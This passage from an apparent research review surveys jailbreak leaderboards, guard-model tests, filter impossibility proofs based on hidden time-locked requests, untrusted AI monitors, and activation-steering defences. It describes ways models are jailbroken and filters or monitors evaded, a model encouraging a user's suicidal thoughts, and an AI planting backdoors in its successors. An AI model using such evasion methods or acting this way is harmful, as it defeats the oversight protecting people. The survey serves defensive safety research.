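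|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak for cyberattacks alone would cost $24 to find on that model.

The $14,000 is a lower bound because no attack succeeded, which leaves no successes from which to calculate an average cost. In a simplified example, if 0.3% of random attacks worked, 1,000 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A test of that size with no successes can therefore rule out success rates much above 0.3%, but not lower ones. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show what a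 criminal would pay.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, although these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of how those models would withstand the kind of attacker Davies worries about. In a different test, Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems, got past the biological weapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives success rates as high as 88%. Cisco's result conflicts with FAR.AI's only if both used a similar standard for a harmful answer.

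FAR.AI's automatic grader probably missed some successful jailbreaks. When researchers checked it against human judgements of 600 responses, it had missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. To count as a success, a response had to give specific, relevant instructions, but the researchers did not check that they would work.

All 360 requests were harmful, so a product could get a perfect score by refusing every question about chemistry and biology. This matters for Fable 5 because FAR.AI tested it in mid-July, before Anthropic loosened the model's strict biology classifier. The looser version may stop just as many attacks, but the July test did not cover it.

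The leaderboard also cannot isolate the effect of the classifiers, because Timm and colleagues saw only the final response and had no copy of Fable 5 without classifiers for comparison. They believe the strongest results come from more than a year of work on several layers of defence at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible and fits what Davies found, but the companies differ in many other ways.

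A newer model is not always safer. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found attack of the kinds in the collection reliably gets it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that passes isn't necessarily secure, but if it fails, its developer has left out protections that competitors already use and have described in public. FAR.AI recommends filters on prompts and answers, monitoring of the model's written reasoning and activations, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions.

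The standard applies to every leading model because an attacker can choose among them. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok for $58.

### Open guard models and unfamiliar prompts

Developers of guard models that anyone can download usually report scores on public collections of harmful prompts, which other developers can train on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best performer on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

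Neither the mix of prompts nor the small number of new ones explains the drop. The public set included about 500 harmless prompts, while nearly all the new prompts were supposed to be harmful. But Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts, so its score would have fallen just as far without the harmless ones. The small number of new prompts adds an uncertainty of only about 8 percentage points.

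The guard may have learned the public prompts, or ones much like them, during training. But Young's new prompts also differed in style. Most public prompts are openly harmful, whereas many of the new ones look like ordinary business or research questions. Since familiarity and style changed together, the test cannot separate their effects. Including openly harmful prompts that were not in the training data would have helped.

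Some of the new prompts may not deserve a refusal. One sample asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving away access or information. A manager planning staff training could easily ask that. The 33.8% therefore partly measures disagreement about which prompts should be refused, and it doesn't show that Qwen3Guard misses two thirds of all new attacks.

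Buyers need a guard whose score falls little on new prompts and remains high. Young suggests judging guards mainly by how little their scores fall, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, dropping from 56.2% to 49.7%. But random guessing would show no drop at all, and no guard in the test classified much more than half of the new prompts correctly.

Young also found that small guards sometimes beat larger ones from the same family. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B classified 59.9% of all the prompts correctly, compared with 48.4% for the version with eight times as many weights. The small guard flagged far more prompts overall, catching 57.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 36% of the harmless ones, while the larger guard caught 21.8% and wrongly flagged 3%. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that larger classifiers catch more attacks, but Anthropic set its classifiers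 to the same rate of false refusals and Young did not, so Young's results don't show whether size helps.

Two guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Users would not normally see a guard's output, but a guard that answers the request has also failed to flag it.

### When is a model "jailbroken"?

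A dispute over one jailbreak kept Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had got past its safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

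Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak minor. Every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The requests also fell within the classifiers' safety margin, so they were probably harmless. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but comparing a jailbroken model with weaker ones is a sensible way to test whether the jailbreak adds danger.

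Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Both this figure and the 4.4% from 2025 come from tests on known attacks, so neither predicts how well a classifier will do against a new one.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, posting screenshots on X as evidence. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Outsiders cannot settle such disputes without an agreed definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful ability, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

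Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks scores each one by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now rate 0, even if the developer had fixed nothing, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

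In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a shared system for rating jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Ratings can cover only the jailbreaks that somebody reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies what they find. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which shares its own results with developers before publication. If other researchers don't report their findings, a model may have known jailbreaks that are missing from public counts.

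### Results from autumn 2026

Newer models are still vulnerable to some attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps the test prompts private so that developers cannot train on them, which avoids one possible cause of the drop in Young's study.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
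|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with biological weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra or 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. In practice, a company might suspend the account first. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with these figures because they measure individual successes. Gray Swan also held a public challenge from November 16 to 27, in which the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

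The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, ran a more realistic test. In spring 2026, its staff covertly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks. *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO published in November, reports that two of the models produced plans for a bomb and the other two produced plans to damage the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the plans feasible after interviewing experts and doing its own research and surveillance. The information was not new, but the models assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

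The safeguards reacted every time by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO's staff got round them with common techniques. One plan per product is too few to calculate a success rate, and the tests took place before Anthropic released Fable 5. The choice of targets also matters, because conventional bombs and attacks on the grid fall largely outside the scope of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Davies's team had found the same weakness when it needed five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harms.

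## Could an outside filter ever catch everything?

Red teaming can find holes in a filter, but it cannot show that none are left. Researchers have therefore turned to mathematical proof, and have mostly proved that certain kinds of filter must fail. The best-known result is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025).

### A message the filter has no time to read

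Ball and colleagues consider a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. Its designers can query the model while they train the filter, but in use the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations. Like most real filters, it runs much faster than the model, because a very large filter would be slow and expensive. It must also accept nearly all ordinary prompts.

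The proof exploits the difference in speed. It uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device from 1996 that its maker can create quickly but that takes anyone else a long, fixed time to solve. The standard version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone who doesn't know them has to do the squarings one after another, because each needs the result of the last, so extra computers don't help. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which gives the same solution.

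Suppose r = 2, t = 1,000, p = 5 and q = 11, so n = 55. The slow route takes 1,000 squarings. But 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 40, so the maker can get the answer, 31, by computing 2¹⁶ mod 55, which takes only four squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n.

In the proof, Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the random choices behind an innocent-looking prompt. They show that, for any varied enough source of harmless prompts, someone could build a model that finds and obeys these hidden requests but almost always treats ordinary prompts normally. No filter can distinguish the prompts with hidden requests from ordinary ones if it runs much faster than the model.

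The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, though decades of experience suggest there is none. Quantum computers could break puzzles based on repeated squaring, but cryptographers have built newer ones on a problem that may resist quantum attacks.

Two further theorems cover a model that actively helps the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. A filter then fails even if it has more computing time than the model, for the same reason that an eavesdropper can't read an encrypted message. Rewriting prompts before the model sees them isn't a general solution either, because a hidden request can survive any edits that a sufficiently robust watermark would survive.

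### Harm that does not show in the answer

A filter that also checks the answer can often avoid the first problem. If an attacker's disguised request gets a model to write out a recipe for mustard gas, the filter can recognise the recipe however good the disguise. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem on outputs concerns harm that is hard to judge from the text, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

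One proof shows that, for any model, there could be a modified model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful answers from the original's safe ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The measure of harm represents an answer's eventual effect on the world, which may take far more computation to work out than the filter can do.

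In the proof, an answer counts as harmful because it contains a hidden time-lock puzzle whose solution is harmful. A poisoner would have to solve the puzzle before using the recipe inside. The theorem is therefore less worrying for recipes than for plans and code whose effects appear only when someone carries them out or runs them.

### What the proof leaves open

The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorems. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the result on prompts means somebody could build a model that a much faster filter could not protect, not that every deployed model can be jailbroken. Harmful prompts for that model would be easy to make. For Claude or ChatGPT, the theorem gives no way to find such a prompt and no estimate of how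 hard it would be to find one.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outsider who can't inspect the model needs a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample defeats the guarantee. They add that artificial-looking flaws can matter. In 2016, a thief took more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, using a weakness that had once seemed contrived. The modified model is also less far-fetched if, as Bengio told 80,000 Hours, an AI that helps design its successors could plant backdoors in them.

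*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, also reports tests of two small guards from 2024 on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma let 79% through. Disguising the prompts so that reading them took extra computation raised these figures to as much as 88% and 92%. Small guards clearly have this weakness, but the disguises involved no serious cryptography, and a better guard might learn to recognise them.

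The theorem does not imply the revised version's conclusion that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. As Marinov and Fitzgerald state it, if the model can do about t steps per token, the theorem covers filters limited to well under t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If t were a trillion and ε were 0.5, those filters would have fewer than a million steps. A filter with a hundredth of the model's computing time would have ten billion, so the theorem would not rule it out.

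These results also don't show that built-in safety would work. A follow-up study used an attack inspired by time-lock puzzles to get forbidden answers from products including Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a failure of the models' safety training, while Quanta Magazine attributes it to the products' filters. If Ball and colleagues are right, hiding a request behind extra computation can defeat safety training as well as filters.

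### Rules that no program can check

A different argument applies even to a guard with unlimited time. For a model that can produce any possible text, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the rule for what is forbidden is *decidable*. A rule is decidable if some program can always work out whether an output breaks it. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete the user's files is not, because no program can predict in every case what another program will eventually do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about dangerous programs and adds that no finite blacklist can cover them all.

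If a rule is undecidable, every guard makes mistakes on infinitely many outputs. But those outputs may almost never occur, and Amer and colleagues stress that their proof sets no minimum error rate. Real models also have a length limit, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, even if it is only a list of correct verdicts too long to build in practice.

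The result on agents is more useful. Software that can inspect and block every action before it happens can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified list of actions. For example, given a list of commands that shut down a monitoring program, it could stop an agent from issuing any of them without predicting the agent's behaviour. But it could not always determine correctly whether a file the agent writes will cause harm when somebody runs it.

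### Certificates for particular classifiers

Researchers can also try to prove that a particular classifier flags everything in a specified region of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tried. Such a proof is called a *certificate*. Regions of sentences are hard to define, so Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, work with the list of numbers that a classifier computes from a text just before its verdict. They calculated these numbers for 10,000 toxic examples and drew a box around them, with a lowest and a highest value for each number.

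Like Anthropic's probe, the classifier ends by converting a weighted total of these numbers, plus a constant, into a probability. To find the lowest possible total in the box, the researchers take the lowest value of each number with a positive weight and the highest value of each number with a negative weight. If even this total gives a probability above the threshold, they have certified the whole box.

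Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and the constant is zero. If the first number lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. That gives a probability of 0.73, so the box passes at a threshold of 0.5. If the second number could reach 4, the lowest total would be −2 and the probability 0.12, so the box would contain a gap.

Kezins and colleagues trained their own three classifiers to detect toxic language, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. All three had gaps, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones. The method can't turn a gap back into text, so some gaps may correspond to no possible prompt.

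The classifiers also missed real examples. The Llama-based one flagged all 100 toxic texts in its test, but it scored at least one of the 10,000 examples at 0.003, below its threshold of 0.80. A single miss guarantees that the large box fails, so for that box the proof adds little to what ordinary testing could find. The study doesn't cover commercial filters or weapons, and the certificates apply only to the classifier's final step.

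A looser method treats the toxic examples as a cloud of points and estimates how much of the cloud the classifier would flag. The estimates were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its estimate to 100%, but the published precision scores imply that false alarms on 100 harmless texts rose from 6 to 59.

### A weak monitor or an untrusted one

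Bengio described a related dilemma to 80,000 Hours. Companies can monitor an agent with a small neural network trained to predict harm, but a more capable agent might find a loophole. Or they can use a monitor as capable as the agent, which roughly doubles the cost. If they trained that monitor in the same way as the agent, its reports might not be honest. Bengio compared such a monitor to a prison guard who can be corrupted. As an example of a company using an equally capable monitor, Wiblin said Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself because it did the job better than other models.

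Marinov and Fitzgerald describe the same difficulty with filters. The theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but its owner would have to make that filter safe too. Anyone who did could use the filter in place of the model.

Ball and colleagues use this argument against Bengio's plan. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI guarding it must be just as capable. One answer is that the first version of Scientist AI would only predict harm, while companies already have agents that do useful work. But a guardrail that saves computing power by specialising in harm could still miss the theorem's hidden requests, which no filter can detect without enough computing time. Bengio wants the guardrail to estimate how reliable its predictions are and reject doubtful cases, but prompts containing these requests look exactly like ordinary ones, so the estimates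 would give no special reason to reject them.

Bengio accepts that a guardrail can't hold against a completely adversarial agent. He would train the agent and the guardrail together, as one neural network that answers two kinds of question, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain. This is possible only in the second step of his plan. In the first, the guardrail surrounds an agent that somebody else trained, and that agent may still learn the guardrail's weak points. Wiblin sees some value in such a guardrail even if it is less intelligent than the agent, because a monitor built differently may be less likely to scheme in its own favour.

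### Looking inside the model, or raising the price

The cryptographic theorems assume the filter sits outside the model. If the model unlocks a hidden request, a probe on its activations might detect it without repeating the computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guards for missing the information in these activations, and Ball and colleagues agree that a filter needs access to the model's internals. Their argument supports Anthropic's decision to screen all traffic with a probe. But no theorem guarantees a probe will detect a hidden request, and a model built to conceal one might represent it in a form that was absent from the probe's training data.

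*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) proposes combining the probabilities that several models assign to an answer, instead of inspecting the answer for hidden content. This should help if the models don't all share the same fault.

A filter can also be worth having if it only makes attacks more expensive. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for the least that attacks will cost on average:

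expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that are attacks, σ is the probability that an attack succeeds, and λ is the minimum loss from a success. If one use in 100,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $0.50 per use. A better filter lowers σ and can also lower α by discouraging attempts. FAR.AI's cost estimates vary widely between products, which suggests that safeguards can make a large difference.

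This defence is weaker when λ is enormous, as it would be for a biological weapon, because even a very small chance that an attack succeeds then means a large expected loss. The effort of getting past a monitor may also do little to deter an AI agent, which could meet the same monitor thousands of times in its ordinary work.

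## Can steering a model's activations make it safe?

A probe can detect that a model is about to help with something dangerous, but another part of the system then has to stop the answer. Activation steering changes the activations so that the model writes a different answer. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues found that it added less than 0.1 milliseconds per token in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026). In tests on open-weight models, steering has made many jailbreaks fail. But strong steering damages the model's other abilities, and steering for an unrelated purpose can weaken its refusals.

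### Finding a direction

Researchers can treat a token's activations at one layer, often several thousand numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Steering assumes that some traits of the model's behaviour, such as its tendency to refuse requests, correspond to directions in that space.

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average its activations for each set, and subtract:

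r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

If each token had only two activations, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), the direction would be (2, −1). A model with refusal training usually refuses the first set and answers the second, so r should point towards refusal. But r may also reflect any other difference between the two sets, such as their subject matter. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for other traits by using pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer, which shows the trait in one prompt and its opposite in the other.

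Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that translates activations into a much longer list, almost all zeros, and then back again:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

h is the original list of activations, z is the long list, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The network learns the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The function σ sets most entries to zero. Training rewards the network for reconstructing h accurately with few non-zero entries in z. Each position in z is called a feature, and ideally it is active only for one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each feature's column in W₂ gives its direction in the model's activations.

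An autoencoder finds features without anyone listing the concepts in advance, but somebody then has to work out what the features represent. Assogba and colleagues used autoencoders with about 65,000 to 131,000 features each.

### Three ways to push

The basic operation adds a multiple of the direction v to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.5, steering adds (0.3, 0.4) to the model's activations for every token. Steering that is always on therefore affects every harmless conversation as well as requests for things like a mustard gas recipe.

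Conditional steering first tests the activations, for example with a classifier, and changes them only if they look dangerous. If the test is accurate, the cook's question goes through without steering.

A third method sets a minimum. It measures how far the activations extend along v, a quantity called the projection, and raises it if it is too low. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call this activation capping, although their version sets a floor, τ:

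h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose h = (1, 0.5) and the floor is 1.5. The projection is 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, which is 0.5 below the floor, so the method adds 0.5v and gets (1.3, 0.9). The new projection is 1.5. If h were (2, 1), its projection would be 2.0 and the method would leave it unchanged, whereas always-on steering with α = 0.5 would move both points.

### Keeping the assistant in character

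Lu and colleagues use capping to counter what they call persona drift. A pretrained model can write in the voice of many characters, and post-training teaches it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. The researchers had three open-weight models play up to 275 other roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

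In simulated conversations, the models' activations stayed near the assistant end of this axis during help with programming or writing. They drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed the models about whether they were conscious. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Nobody had tried to jailbreak the model, and a filter for weapons requests would not have caught the exchange. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model's replies identified the distress and suggested contact with other people.

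The researchers also tried 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told the models to act as characters willing to do harm. Between 65% and 89% of these worked on the unprotected models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But a model that had responded harmfully to 65% of the prompts would still do so for about 26%, which is a serious gap. The researchers chose the floor and layers that did best on these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones. Every prompt relied on changing the model's persona, so the result provides little evidence about jailbreaks that work in other ways.

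A floor that suits English may not suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) calculated the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Similarity to the English axis was 0.91 for Spanish but only 0.38 for Swahili.

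With the floor set for English, the model's average state in ordinary conversation was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages. Capping would therefore alter ordinary answers in languages such as Swahili while mostly leaving English ones alone. The changes would be largest in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues measured only these averages, so it is unclear how much the answers would suffer. A developer could set a separate floor for each language, but would then have to test each one.

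### Undoing the effect of a jailbreak

Assogba and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, designed their method, CC-Delta, for a wider range of jailbreaks. It compares the same harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak. If the request is for a mustard gas recipe, those words appear in both prompts, and CC-Delta uses a sparse autoencoder to find features whose values on those words differ between the two. Features that change consistently across many different requests probably reflect the jailbreak rather than the subject of the request. CC-Delta then pushes those features back towards their values without the jailbreak.

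The selected features are often hard to interpret. The top one for Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about free speech law, which seems relevant, but another in the top four appears to concern healthy drinks. All of the top 25 were less active when a request was put inside a jailbreak than when it was made plainly. This suggests that jailbreaks often work by suppressing something the model would otherwise detect.

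Once its settings are fixed, CC-Delta only adds one list of numbers to the model's activations, so it is always on. The researchers tested it on four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They used 12 fixed jailbreaks and one adaptive attack, in which another model rewrites the prompt up to 20 times in response to the target's answers. They also tested OpenAI's Moderation API, a guardrail classifier, on the same attacks.

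The table gives safety scores out of 100, where a higher score means less harmful help. CC-Delta's strength is limited so that no measure of usefulness (general knowledge, instruction following or fluency) falls by more than 10 points.

| Model | Fixed attacks: no defence | CC-Delta | Moderation API on answers | Adaptive attack: no defence | CC-Delta | Moderation API on answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
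| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 77.3 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 19.4 | 25.2 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 17.3 | 36.4 | 41.3 |

The Moderation API scored higher than CC-Delta on every model in both tests, whether it screened the answers or the prompts.

CC-Delta can overtake the API if it steers harder. Under the adaptive attack, it leads on three models if each measure of usefulness may fall by up to 25 points, and on all four if the limit is 50. With the 50-point limit, its safety scores are between 77 and 93, but average usefulness falls from about 85 to around 60 on the three larger models. With no limit, its safety scores against the fixed attacks reach about 99, but fluency drops to 20 out of 100 or lower, which leaves the model too incoherent to give harmful instructions.

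Assogba and colleagues emphasise that CC-Delta can reach safety levels the API cannot. For a product people use for ordinary work, the results at the 10-point limit are more relevant, and the API does better there. The comparison does favour the API in one way. Because the API leaves the model unchanged, the researchers gave it the undefended model's usefulness scores and subtracted nothing for harmless requests it would block. The researchers see the two methods as complementary, and a company could use both.

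CC-Delta also competes with a much simpler defence, which adds a few sentences reminding the model to be responsible. This reminder raised safety against the fixed attacks by 6 to 11 points, with almost no change in average usefulness. On Llama, it scored 77.3, better than CC-Delta at the 10-point limit. CC-Delta's clearest advantage is over ordinary steering with a difference of averages, which did not improve Llama's safety under the same limit.

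The researchers also tried latent adversarial training, which changes the weights so that a model behaves safely even when its activations are disturbed. On Qwen, this gave a safety score of 79.5 and lowered average usefulness by less than 2 points, beating CC-Delta on both measures. On Llama, it raised safety to 99.8 but cut average usefulness from 84 to 36. Retraining may be better or worse than steering, depending on the model.

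### Steering only when something looks wrong

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, try to avoid the cost of steering all the time. Their method, BarrierSteer, uses small neural networks to give the model's activations a safety score, b. A score of zero or more counts as safe. If the score is negative, the method finds the smallest change to the activations that satisfies this rule:

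estimated rise in b over one token ≥ α × (distance of b below zero)

If b is −2 and α is 0.01, the score has to rise by at least 0.02. If the activations are already moving towards safety that quickly, the method adds nothing. Otherwise it adds just enough to meet the target, in a direction that it recalculates for each token. In a separate test, Tran and colleagues used the same networks only to decide when to apply a fixed direction. This stopped far fewer attacks, so the changing direction contributes to the result as well as the timing.

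The researchers prove, under some assumptions about how activations change from one token to the next, that these corrections move the model's activations towards the region the networks classify as safe. The networks could still be wrong about which activations lead to harmful text, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the answers are safe.

The next table shows attack success rates and false refusals, in percent, before and after adding BarrierSteer.

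| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | False refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

The near-perfect figures for fixed attacks come from networks trained on the same nine attack methods, though with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack is a better test because it was not part of the training. BarrierSteer reduced that attack's success to almost nothing on Llama 2 but made only a modest difference on Gemma, where the results also varied widely between runs.

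General knowledge hardly changed at this strength, and three of the models stayed within 2 points of their original scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Qwen2's score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Other steering methods lowered it about as much, so a small model may be especially easy to disrupt. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Qwen2 from 25% to 3% but raised false refusals from 29% to 77%.

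A developer with a good activation classifier could instead stop the answer when the score turns negative. Steering is the better choice if it produces a safe and useful answer, such as an explanation of why mustard gas is dangerous. Attack success rates do not measure whether it does, because a refusal, a helpful warning and a string of nonsense can all count as a failed attack.

### When a prompt works better

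The reminder's good results against CC-Delta fit an earlier finding. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether various methods could make two Gemma 2 models work a chosen concept into their answers. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The researchers combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

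score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 would score 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method gets no credit for producing nonsense that mentions the concept.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Further training of the model (three methods) | 0.615–0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method that learns its direction from examples | 0.543 |
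| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

The difference of averages was much better at detecting concepts than at inserting them. It was among the best methods for telling whether a passage contained a concept, slightly better than asking a language model. Activations seem easier to read than to control, which may help explain why probes have reached commercial products sooner.

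Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the low score for autoencoders partly to poor choices of feature. They matched features to the tags people had put on online forum posts, discarded features with little influence on the model's output, and chose a separate strength for each remaining one. With these changes, autoencoders came close to one of the methods of further training but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has a built-in advantage in this test because the models had been trained to follow instructions.

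AxBench did not test steering against attackers, where it might be more useful. A user can write a prompt that contradicts the developer's instructions, but can't turn off steering with a prompt. The results from Tran and colleagues only partly support this argument. On Ministral, a reminder in the prompt did not reduce the adaptive attack's success rate, which was 74%, compared with 20% under BarrierSteer. On Llama 2, the reminder and BarrierSteer both cut the success rate to 2%, but the reminder also made the model refuse 68% of harmless requests.

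### Weakening refusals by accident

Developers may also steer a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as changing its personality. Li and colleagues tested how this affects refusals in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Without steering, Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. Across all the models and traits, steering increased the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and reduced it by as much as 50.

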